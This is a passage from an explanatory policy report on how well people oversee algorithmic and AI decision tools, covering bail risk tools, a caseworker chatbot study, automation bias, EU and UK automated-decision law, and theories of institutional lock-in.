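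Judges paid attention to the tool. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the point where its advice switched from release to detention. But they still overrode its advice in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Because the tool recommended release far more often, slightly more than half of all overrides were harsher than its advice.

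A judge may override a tool out of general leniency or severity, without claiming to predict any better. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a tool that released the 80% it rated safest. The judge had detained some of that 80%, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the researchers could use other judges' cases to estimate how the whole group would have behaved. They used the outcomes for lenient judges, who released nearly everyone below a given score, and the trend across the rest.

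On this measure, when judges overrode the tool, 90% of them did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The successful judges had similar politics and years of experience to the others, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool did not have. When asked what mattered in setting money bail, the successful judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. The less successful judges put more emphasis on demographic factors such as race, and in practice they gave too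 much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted after a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, detaining more low-risk people without detectably reducing misconduct.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the best 10%, so they can't be used to limit overrides of the tool to that group. The number of overrides also depends partly on defendants' finances, because the study classifies anyone who could not pay bail as detained, even if the judge expected them to pay.

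The court also gave human judgement little chance to add anything. Judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail, and judges typically asked no questions. They might have done better with time to find out things the report left out.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

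The cleanest way to test whether advice helps is to give it in some cases and withhold it in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first arrests from a trial of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scores defendants using their age and nine factors from their criminal history, and a formula combines the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. The trial randomly determined whether the judge saw this material in each case.

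Even a randomised trial has missing outcomes. A judge's mistake is visible when someone they release commits a crime, but not when they demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, because that person was never released on one.

Randomisation gets around part of this. Suppose that a trial produced these results, with 100 similar defendants in each group:

| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
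|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 50 | 53 |
| Released, then arrested | 20 | 22 |
| Cash bail, outcome unknown | 30 | 25 |

The number of people who would have behaved well if released, *N*, is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. The judge imposed unnecessary bail on *N* − 50 people without advice and *N* − 53 with it. So whatever *N* is, advice led to three fewer unnecessary bail decisions and two more releases that ended in an arrest, which makes one fewer mistake overall if both kinds count equally.

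The real trial showed no significant difference in either kind of mistake. One reason is that the advice changed few decisions. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. There was also no sign that the judge was good at choosing when to override it.

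Comparing the judge with the tool alone is harder, because the tool never decided a case. Where it recommended release and the judge imposed bail, no one knows what the defendant would have done if released without bail. The researchers could therefore only calculate a range, from the best possible result for the tool to the worst. The range still showed that following the tool alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, with no clear difference in how many released defendants were arrested again.

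Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand for cash counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release that leads to an arrest. Below that ratio, including when the two mistakes count equally, the results for the whole sample were inconclusive. The tool was not clearly preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

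The researchers also had Llama 3, an open-weight language model, decide the cases. It too was harsher than the judge, and it imposed more unnecessary cash bail in every group they examined. This is weak evidence about newer and much stronger models. Llama 3 also received only the risk tool's inputs, so it could not use a language model's main advantage, the ability to read a case file.

These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, in one county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. They need not conflict with the finding that a risk tool beat 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool to each judge's release rate and tested how well it ranked people by risk. The Wisconsin analysis took its tool's recommendations as they were, including the threshold at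 which they switched from release to bail. A tool can rank defendants better than most judges and still give poor advice because somebody set that threshold too low. An office that buys a tool for its accurate predictions should therefore check separately who set the threshold, and why.

### What override rates can show

Override rates are easier to collect than trial results, so critics of automated systems often rely on them. Some are very low. Staff in Poland's job centres changed the computer's profile of an unemployed person in less than 1% of cases. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again, and they change its risk level in about 5% of cases. By comparison, the American judges' override rates of 18% and roughly 25–30% seem to show healthy independence.

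But the rate alone cannot distinguish good oversight from bad. Imagine three offices that each decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases with the same software, which is wrong in 50 of them:

| | Cases overridden | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Office B | 50, all well chosen | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Office C | 50, chosen at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |

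Offices B and C both have an override rate of 5%, but B's staff correct every error, while C's staff nearly double the number of errors. Office A's staff appear to rubber-stamp the tool's advice, but they do better than C's. Among the actual bail judges, too, the best and worst overrode the tool about equally often. Angelova and colleagues also cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), which found that managers who more often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees.

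Poland's override rate was low partly because the procedure made it difficult to change a profile. The stakes also differ, so a 5% override rate might be far too low in Spain but reasonable in Poland. A Spanish officer who leaves a risk level too low may expose a woman to an attack, whereas a Polish clerk who accepted a wrong profile mostly affected which training or job scheme somebody could apply for.

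To find out whether staff defer too much, an agency needs to know how often they catch the software's errors. It can have independent experts review a random sample of cases, including those in which staff agreed with the software. It can also test staff by giving them advice it knows is wrong.

### Caseworkers and chatbots

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food stamps but do not decide who gets them. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance so that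 the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

| | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| Chatbot right 53–73% of the time | 57% |
| Chatbot right 80–93% of the time | 73% |
| Chatbot right 96–100% of the time | 76% |

Even mediocre chatbots helped caseworkers on average, but a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by roughly two-thirds on easy questions, which about 75% of the control group answered correctly. Many caseworkers evidently gave up an answer they would have got right on their own.

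The same caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Once the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, further gains in its accuracy helped them little, which the researchers call an "AI underreliance plateau".

People trust a chatbot both too much and too little, possibly because they follow its advice about equally often whether it is good or bad. Caseworkers said they followed the suggestions about 70% of the time, and their agreement did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Years of experience made little difference. Someone who follows advice 70% of the time without being able to judge it will accept many of a bad chatbot's errors and reject much of a good one's correct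 advice.

The caseworkers worked under unusual conditions. Only 4% said they were very familiar with the material, and more than a third failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, whereas in an office they could consult a manual or ask a colleague. But in an office they might also have less time than the 37 seconds they typically spent on a question, and a client's benefits would depend on the answer.

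Staff may also use a tool less over time. The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a trial and a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles. It reports that accuracy rose by 40% on average but that use of the chatbot tended to decline. A tool can do well in a test where its suggestions appear automatically and still have little effect on daily work if staff have to open it and type a question.

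Results also vary by task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) found that Central Bank of Ireland staff with access to generative AI did better on a task that involved understanding documents but worse on one that involved analysing data. There is still little evidence on officials who use language models to decide cases. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review, describes research on modern AI-driven workplaces as limited.

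People's opinion of an adviser is a poor predictor of whether they follow its advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had members of the public decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. An agency that surveys its staff about a new system may therefore learn whether they like it but not how it affects their decisions.

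### Do people and AI do better together?

The caseworkers with the best chatbots scored far higher than caseworkers alone but about 20 points lower than the chatbots alone. This matches the average result from Vaccaro and colleagues, who also found that people generally did better with AI than without it. The shortfall they found was concentrated in decision-making tasks, while the combination more often helped with creating something, such as a text.

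That is a problem for governing institutions, whose work consists largely of decisions. But a better score for the machine is not enough reason to remove the human, because an agency that has just bought a chatbot usually doesn't know the correct answers, as an experimenter does. The Los Angeles chatbot that inspired the caseworker study got 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions right, but 76% when it had to answer the same questions in its own words. An agency that relied on the first figure would overestimate how safe it was to let the chatbot answer clients directly.

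A better arrangement would be to divide the cases, as in the hypothetical office that left its rare cases to staff, though this helps only if the tool is good at some part of the work. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to work out such a division for bail and found that the risk tool was worth showing to a judge only for defendants with both fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence. The gain was tiny, at about one fewer mistake per 100 cases.

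### When people defer and when they resist

The most direct evidence on why officials follow advice suggests that it protects them from blame. Judges may face public anger when someone they release commits a serious crime, but rarely when they jail a harmless person. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a natural experiment in Kentucky in which judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same, so judges were responding to something other than new information about risk. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can say that the official tool advised release.

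This is compatible with the small rise in Kentucky's overall release rate, because a recommendation can sway an undecided judge without moving one who has a firm view. It also suggests that an agency could change its staff's decisions by rewording the advice, without improving the software.

For a few weeks, elections change which decisions judges are likely to be blamed for. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the tool more often without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

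Paperwork can also encourage officials to follow algorithmic advice. Home Office officials have to justify their decision only when they reject IPIC's recommendation, so agreeing saves them time as well as reducing the risk of blame. In Dane County, the judge could ignore the tool with little consequence, and often did.

Blame and effort explain how often people defer, but whether they defer in the right cases depends more on what they know. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault once caused a child welfare screening tool to show some incorrect risk scores. Staff who took calls about possible abuse were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even though overriding the tool could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. The food-stamp caseworkers, by contrast, had only a short description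 of a client and an unfamiliar rule.

By this standard, there is a stronger case for letting Australia's aged care assessors override the algorithm than for letting most bail judges do so. The assessors conduct long interviews and can learn things that the algorithm doesn't use, whereas a bail judge with a five-minute hearing learns little beyond the report. But people can misuse extra information, as did the judges who overreacted to an out-of-state address.

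People also need to know how good the system is. Gosciak and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI tool raised accuracy only when people had a realistic idea of its performance. Few officials can get that idea from daily work. A fraud investigator might never hear that an accusation was false, and a judge never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Green objects to human oversight policies because people often cannot do the checking expected of them, and that objection is strongest in jobs like these. An agency could help by regularly showing each official a sample of their past cases, with the system's advice, their own decision and an independent reviewer's opinion. It would have to do this while some staff could still judge a case unaided, because once those skills had faded over the years, the reviewers might need the software's help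 too.

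## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Many laws give people a right to a human decision-maker, regardless of the experimental evidence on how well humans check software. Lawmakers have had to settle what counts as a human decision, who has to ask for one, and what the human must be able to do.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The European Union's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

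An institution may still automate a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards of its own.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a bank could have an employee approve whatever the software recommends and then argue that a person made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on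 her. It told her her score and roughly how it was calculated, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court disagreed. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated. The score also affected people significantly, since the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the score is itself the automated decision. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank were the only one making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

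The ruling deals well with the problem of a person who only signs. Its test is how far the score determines the outcome, so a signature added afterwards makes no difference. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an institution can break it even if nobody complains.

Still, applying the ruling requires evidence of how lenders use the score. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks used it. The Court did not say how often a low score must lead to refusal for a lender to count as drawing "strongly" on it, and applicants can rarely find out how often it does. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one agency both runs the software and signs the results, because the Court's reasoning depended partly on SCHUFA and the bank being separate.

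The ruling gives a lender that wants to avoid Article 22 a reason to show that its staff sometimes depart from the score. The law is working if they do so because they have learned something about the applicant. But staff could also reverse a few decisions just for appearances, which would probably add errors.

The Court left it to the German court to check whether a German law on scoring validly authorised what SCHUFA did, and did not ban credit scoring.

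Article 22 may change, as the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025. According to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, the Commission wants to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. An early draft by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seemed to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. On 21 October, the Council announced its agreed position on the wider package in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It must still negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not adopted a position by then, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The existing text applies until the Council and Parliament agree.

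### What overseers must be able to do under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses the quality of human oversight. It covers high-risk AI systems, including many of those used for credit assessment, public benefits, and life and health insurance. The company that develops such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

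- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 also requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

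Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an official's signature isn't enough if the official isn't allowed to reject the system's recommendation. But the article concerns what overseers are able to do, and people who know about automation bias can still suffer from it. An agency could meet the requirements on paper with a training course and an override button, without ever finding out whether its staff catch errors.

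The Act also covers less software than Article 22. Its definition of AI generally excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. A fixed-rule system like Michigan's MiDAS might therefore fall outside Article 14, but Article 22 would apply to its automatic findings.

Institutions do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, by the leasing trade association Leaseurope. *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists human oversight among the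 delayed duties. Lenders and benefit agencies therefore have 16 more months to introduce systems without meeting the Act's standard for overseers.

### Britain replaces a ban with a right of challenge

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules have applied in full since 5 February 2026, lets institutions automate most significant decisions about people. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making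 guidance*.

There is a reasonable case for letting software decide and giving people a right to challenge the result. If software approves a loan in two minutes, the borrower gains nothing from waiting for a clerk to sign it. Human reviewers can then focus on the people who are unhappy with the result.

Many people with good grounds for a challenge never make one. Only 18% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals of nursing-facility care were appealed, but the insurers reversed nearly all of those. If software wrongly refused 1,000 people and they appealed at that rate, 820 would get no human review.

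When an exception to the EU rule applies, the person will often have to ask for human intervention, which is much the same weakness as in the British rule. Governments can also pass laws that authorise their own agencies to automate. For benefits and fines, the two rules may therefore be closer in practice than the word "ban" suggests.

The British Act addresses rubber-stamping more explicitly than Article 22. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about the new rules until 29 May. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator spoke to 30 employers about recruitment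 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, but an employer that doesn't know it has automated a decision is unlikely to tell applicants that they can challenge it.

Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The regulations could settle difficult cases, but the power to make them lets a government that uses automated systems influence the standard its own staff must meet.

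The Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". If an officer approved every recommendation within a second, the decisions would not count as entirely automated, because the officer could have rejected them.

Police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold the usual safeguards, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect may therefore automatically get the human review that a loan applicant has to request.

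### Australia's planned framework

Australia has no general law on automated decisions by federal agencies. In 2023, the Robodebt royal commission called on the government to consider one (Attorney-General's Department, *Use of automated decision-making by government*). The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026, the government made a framework for automated decision-making one of its five AI safety priorities and assigned the Attorney-General to develop it (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September to make such a framework compulsory (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026).

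From 10 December, a narrower duty will require companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their computer programs make and what personal information those programs use, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). This may help people discover that software is involved, but it does not give them a human decision-maker.

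For now, whether a new law requires a human decision-maker depends largely on how Parliament examines it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns officials who commission legislation that Senate committees will ask whether a bill automates discretionary decisions, and whether a system could "fetter" discretion by applying fixed criteria to cases that a person should judge on their merits.

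The aged care algorithm largely avoids this check because the rules fix the criteria for each funding level, leaving officials little discretion to fetter. A new framework that covered only decisions made by computers could also miss the aged care system, because a delegate still formally makes the decision. To cover it, the framework would have to include decisions that a person formally makes but has no power to change.

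### Green's objection to oversight policies

Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and raises an objection that closing such loopholes would not resolve. Some of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, others emphasise that staff may depart from the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that they all assume people can do the checking expected of them, which policymakers have not tested.

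The experiments on bail and food stamps give good reason to doubt this assumption. A rule against solely automated decisions has little effect if an agency can comply by adding a person who agrees with the software. Letting staff override the software helps only if they do so in the right cases. Requiring "meaningful" human involvement leaves open what an agency should do to achieve it.

Green also objects that human oversight can make a bad system seem acceptable. An agency can answer worries about errors or bias by pointing out that a person has the final say. If that person can't catch the errors, the public has a false sense of security and the agency has avoided asking whether it should use the system at all. When something goes wrong, managers and software companies can also shift the blame to the employee who approved the result. The Australian health department did something similar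 when it attributed wrong aged care results to assessors' data entry, even though it had stopped assessors from correcting those results.

Green proposes moving the main check to before an agency adopts a system. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the kind of decision in question and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

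Green's proposal might have stopped MiDAS. Michigan would have had to explain how software could tell whether a claimant intended to deceive, and a trial run could have revealed that investigators were confirming many false accusations. Taylor Fry's advice to first run the Australian aged care algorithm alongside human assessments resembles Green's proposal.

Under this proposal, small agencies may lack the money or expertise to run a proper trial, and staff who are alert during a three-month test may defer to the system more after three years. Democratic approval does not guarantee that staff will keep the power to override a system, since Australia's government removed the aged care override through its normal budget process. A more basic problem is that a demanding test for new systems protects whatever process already exists. If mortgage lenders had needed strong evidence to adopt software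 but none to keep their underwriters, borrowers whom underwriters wrongly doubted would have waited longer for loans. A fair test would hold the existing human process to the same standard as its replacement.

### Reasons to keep a person involved

People do catch some errors. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County noticed many of the faulty risk scores they received. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes a study of more than 32,000 medical scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right nearly nine times out of ten.

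However, radiologists have advantages that many officials lack. They can examine the scan themselves, and further tests may show who was right. The study's figures also cover only disagreements, so they don't show how often radiologists accepted a wrong result. The same article cites a review in which wrong advice from a machine increased incorrect human decisions by about a quarter. The evidence supports review by people with independent information, but not the broader claim that any human review helps.

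Another reason to require a human decision-maker is that a person can listen. Someone with the power to cancel fines could have helped Dutch drivers who had proof that a road sign was missing. Many people also want a hearing for its own sake, and error rates don't measure that. But neither benefit requires a human in every decision. A right to prompt review by somebody with real authority could provide both, if people know about it and can use it easily.

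Human involvement is also supposed to keep someone responsible. The World Economic Forum's article describes Diana, a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's mistakes. She questions and corrects its output, which the article presents as good practice. Holding her responsible is fair if she has the time, information and authority to reject the model's decisions. Without them, her role is only to take the blame. A FedScoop commentary makes a similar point about American government, where a reviewer may satisfy a legal requirement without the expertise or support to challenge the system.

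Responsibility for a decision can fall on someone other than the last person who handled the file. In the case of the cancelled humanities grants, the American court held officials responsible for relying on ChatGPT's answers. Courts could apply the same reasoning to managers who select a system and set its thresholds, even if a junior employee approves each result.

### What each rule makes costly

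Oversight rules also influence decisions by making some options more work than others, which gives busy officials a reason to choose the easier ones.

| Rule or proposal | What it makes harder | What stays easy |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office procedure for IPIC | Rejecting a recommendation, which requires an explanation | Accepting one |
| Australian aged care rules | Correcting a funding level, which assessors can't do themselves | Accepting the algorithm's result |
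| California's law on medical necessity | Refusing care, which requires a qualified professional | Approving care |
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Relying heavily on a score without a legal basis | Using a score as one factor among several |
| Britain's 2025 Act | Getting a human review, which the affected person must request | Automating most decisions |
| Green's proposal | Adopting a system | Keeping the existing process |

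Some of the oversight policies that Green examined also require staff to justify overrides in writing. The explanations are a useful record of why people disagreed with the software, but having to write them discourages overrides. Suppose an official disagrees with the software in four cases a day and needs 15 minutes to write each explanation. Overriding the software would then take an hour a day longer than accepting its recommendations.

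The agency could instead choose four of the 40 cases at random, before the official has decided them, and require an explanation of the decision either way. This would still take an hour, but disagreeing would no longer create extra work. Over 20 working days, the agency would collect about 72 explanations of agreement and eight of disagreement, instead of 80 of disagreement and none of agreement. If it was worried about careless overrides, it could require explanations for more of them, though this would bring back some of the pressure to agree.

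Few laws penalise an institution for losing the ability to judge cases. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, bans obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms that control AI, and the World Economic Forum's article suggests that an organisation could break it by letting its staff's judgement deteriorate. That is a broad reading, since the ban seems aimed at more direct interference. Elsewhere, an institution can usually save money by cutting the training that produces competent reviewers. European institutions that do this before December 2027 may struggle to find the overseers that the AI Act requires.

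## How reliance becomes hard to reverse: theories of lock-in

An institution that has cut its training and lost its experienced reviewers may want to return to human judgement but be unable to afford it. Economists have studied this kind of lock-in since the 1980s, mostly in technology markets, and political scientists later applied the economists' ideas to government. Some researchers now make a much larger claim, with less evidence, that AI could leave people with permanently less influence over their own societies.

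### Arthur's model of increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of lock-in. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he considered two technologies that each become more useful as more people adopt them.

Suppose eleven similar agencies must each choose between automating their decisions and leaving them to people. An agency gets a yearly benefit of 6 + 0.5n from automating, where n is how many of the other ten have automated, and 8 + 0.5(10 − n) from leaving decisions to people. Each other agency that makes the same choice adds 0.5 to the benefit, for example because the agencies can share data or training courses.

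| Other agencies that have automated (n) | Benefit from automating | Benefit from human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 13 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 11 | 8 |

When n is above 7, an agency does better by automating. If all eleven agencies automate, each gets a benefit of 11, although each would get 13 if they all kept human decisions. No agency will return to human decisions on its own, because its benefit would fall from 11 to 8.

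These agencies would never automate on their own, since human decisions are better for each of them at the start. But if central government ordered eight of them to automate, the other three would follow, and all eleven would stay automated after the order lapsed. To reverse this, five agencies would have to return to human decisions at the same time. Each would get only 10 at first, less than the 11 it got from automation, and would get 13 once the other six had followed.

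In Arthur's own model, chance can push adopters toward one option, because they have different preferences and choose one after another. For example, a long line of agencies might contain two kinds, in equal numbers and random order. Busy agencies start with a benefit of 7 from automating and 6 from human decisions. Agencies with complicated cases start with 6 from automating and 9 from human decisions. For both kinds, the benefit of an option rises by 0.5 for every earlier agency that chose it, and no agency can switch later.

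At first, each agency follows its own preference. But if automation gets seven agencies ahead, its extra 3.5 points outweigh the 3-point preference of the agencies with complicated cases, and every later agency automates. If human decisions get three ahead, their extra 1.5 points outweigh the busy agencies' 1-point preference, and no later agency automates. Until then, each new agency is equally likely to shift the lead by one in either direction, so automation gets seven ahead before human decisions get three ahead 30% of the time. Automation can therefore win by luck, even though human decisions start out worth one point more on average.

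*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the published version of the model, adds that expectations can make lock-in more likely. An agency that expects its neighbours to automate has a reason to automate before they do.

Arthur concludes that the timing of policy matters a great deal. In the example with eleven agencies, a subsidy of just over 1 would keep an undecided agency on the human path when eight others have automated, but the subsidy would have to exceed 3 when all ten have. Acting early is cheaper, but governments then know less about which option will turn out better.

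The model applies only where benefits keep rising as adoption grows. Where benefits level off or fall, two technologies can share a market. For example, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s because the slower one could handle more grades of cotton. Software and human judgement could coexist for a similar reason, if software handles common cases well and people are better at unusual ones.

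Arthur also acknowledges that the most common kind of lock-in fits none of his formal models. In these cases, people adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, build other things around it, and find it hard to leave when conditions change. Classic FICO, the credit score that American mortgage lenders had to use for almost 30 years, is closer to this description than to a competition decided by luck.

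### Why governments may be especially prone to lock-in

Dedyaev's ratchet theory of welfare systems builds on the work of Paul Pierson, who brought these ideas to the study of government. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur's work, and all of them can apply to an automated agency:

- **Set-up costs:** Michigan had spent $47 million on its unemployment system, MiDAS, and would have had to pay again for a replacement.
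- **Learning:** Staff get better at using a system, as lenders' employees did when they learned which changes to an application would get it accepted.
- **Coordination:** A system is worth more when courts, contractors and other agencies use compatible ones.
- **Expectations:** People avoid investing in an option that they expect others to abandon, such as a career in manual underwriting.

Pierson argues that politics makes these forces stronger. A customer can leave a bad company, but someone claiming unemployment benefit can't go to a rival agency. Changing a public system usually requires many people to act together, and each may wait for the others. Those in power can also change the rules in their own favour. British ministers, for example, could do this when they regulate what counts as meaningful human involvement.

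Mistakes are also harder to recognise in politics than in business. Managers of a company that loses money can tell that something is wrong, whereas Michigan's rising count of fraud findings looked like success. Pierson adds that people tend to accept information that confirms their existing view of a complicated system and filter out the rest. Even politicians who see a mistake may not correct it, because they often think only as far as the next election and most political institutions make it easier to block a change than to pass one.

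As evidence of persistence, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American associations that had enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above that level a century or more after their founding. This doesn't establish lock-in, since some of those associations may have lasted because members liked them.

### Were the supposed lock-ins just good choices?

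The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think harmful lock-in is rare, and they have disputed its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur says QWERTY's inventor arranged the letters to stop the typebars from jamming, and mentions reports that the later Dvorak layout is 35% faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor. If they are right, typists stayed with QWERTY because they had little to gain from changing.

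In their general argument, which Pierson sets out and answers, Liebowitz and Margolis first set aside cases where people made the best choice they could with the information they had. Such a choice may look bad later, but they don't think it makes sense to call it inefficient. They then argue that markets will usually correct the remaining cases, because an investor can make money by paying for the switch to an option that is clearly better in the long run.

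Pierson replies that a historian still wants to know why a society ended up where it did, even if no one was at fault. He also doubts that the market argument applies to government. Nobody can patent a better benefit agency or raise capital to compete with the existing one, so no investor profits from correcting the mistake.

The objection is still useful because the cost of changing is real. Suppose the eleven agencies could all return to human decisions for a one-off cost of 10 each, and each would then gain 2 a year. They would recover the money in five years, so the change would be worthwhile. But a minister who expected to leave office in three years would see a cost of 10 and a gain of 6. If the cost were 60, the agencies would need 30 years to recover it, and keeping the software would probably be sensible. Anyone who claims that an arrangement is locked in and harmful therefore has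 to estimate the cost of changing it and explain why the people who could pay for the change don't.

### When wider use makes the results worse

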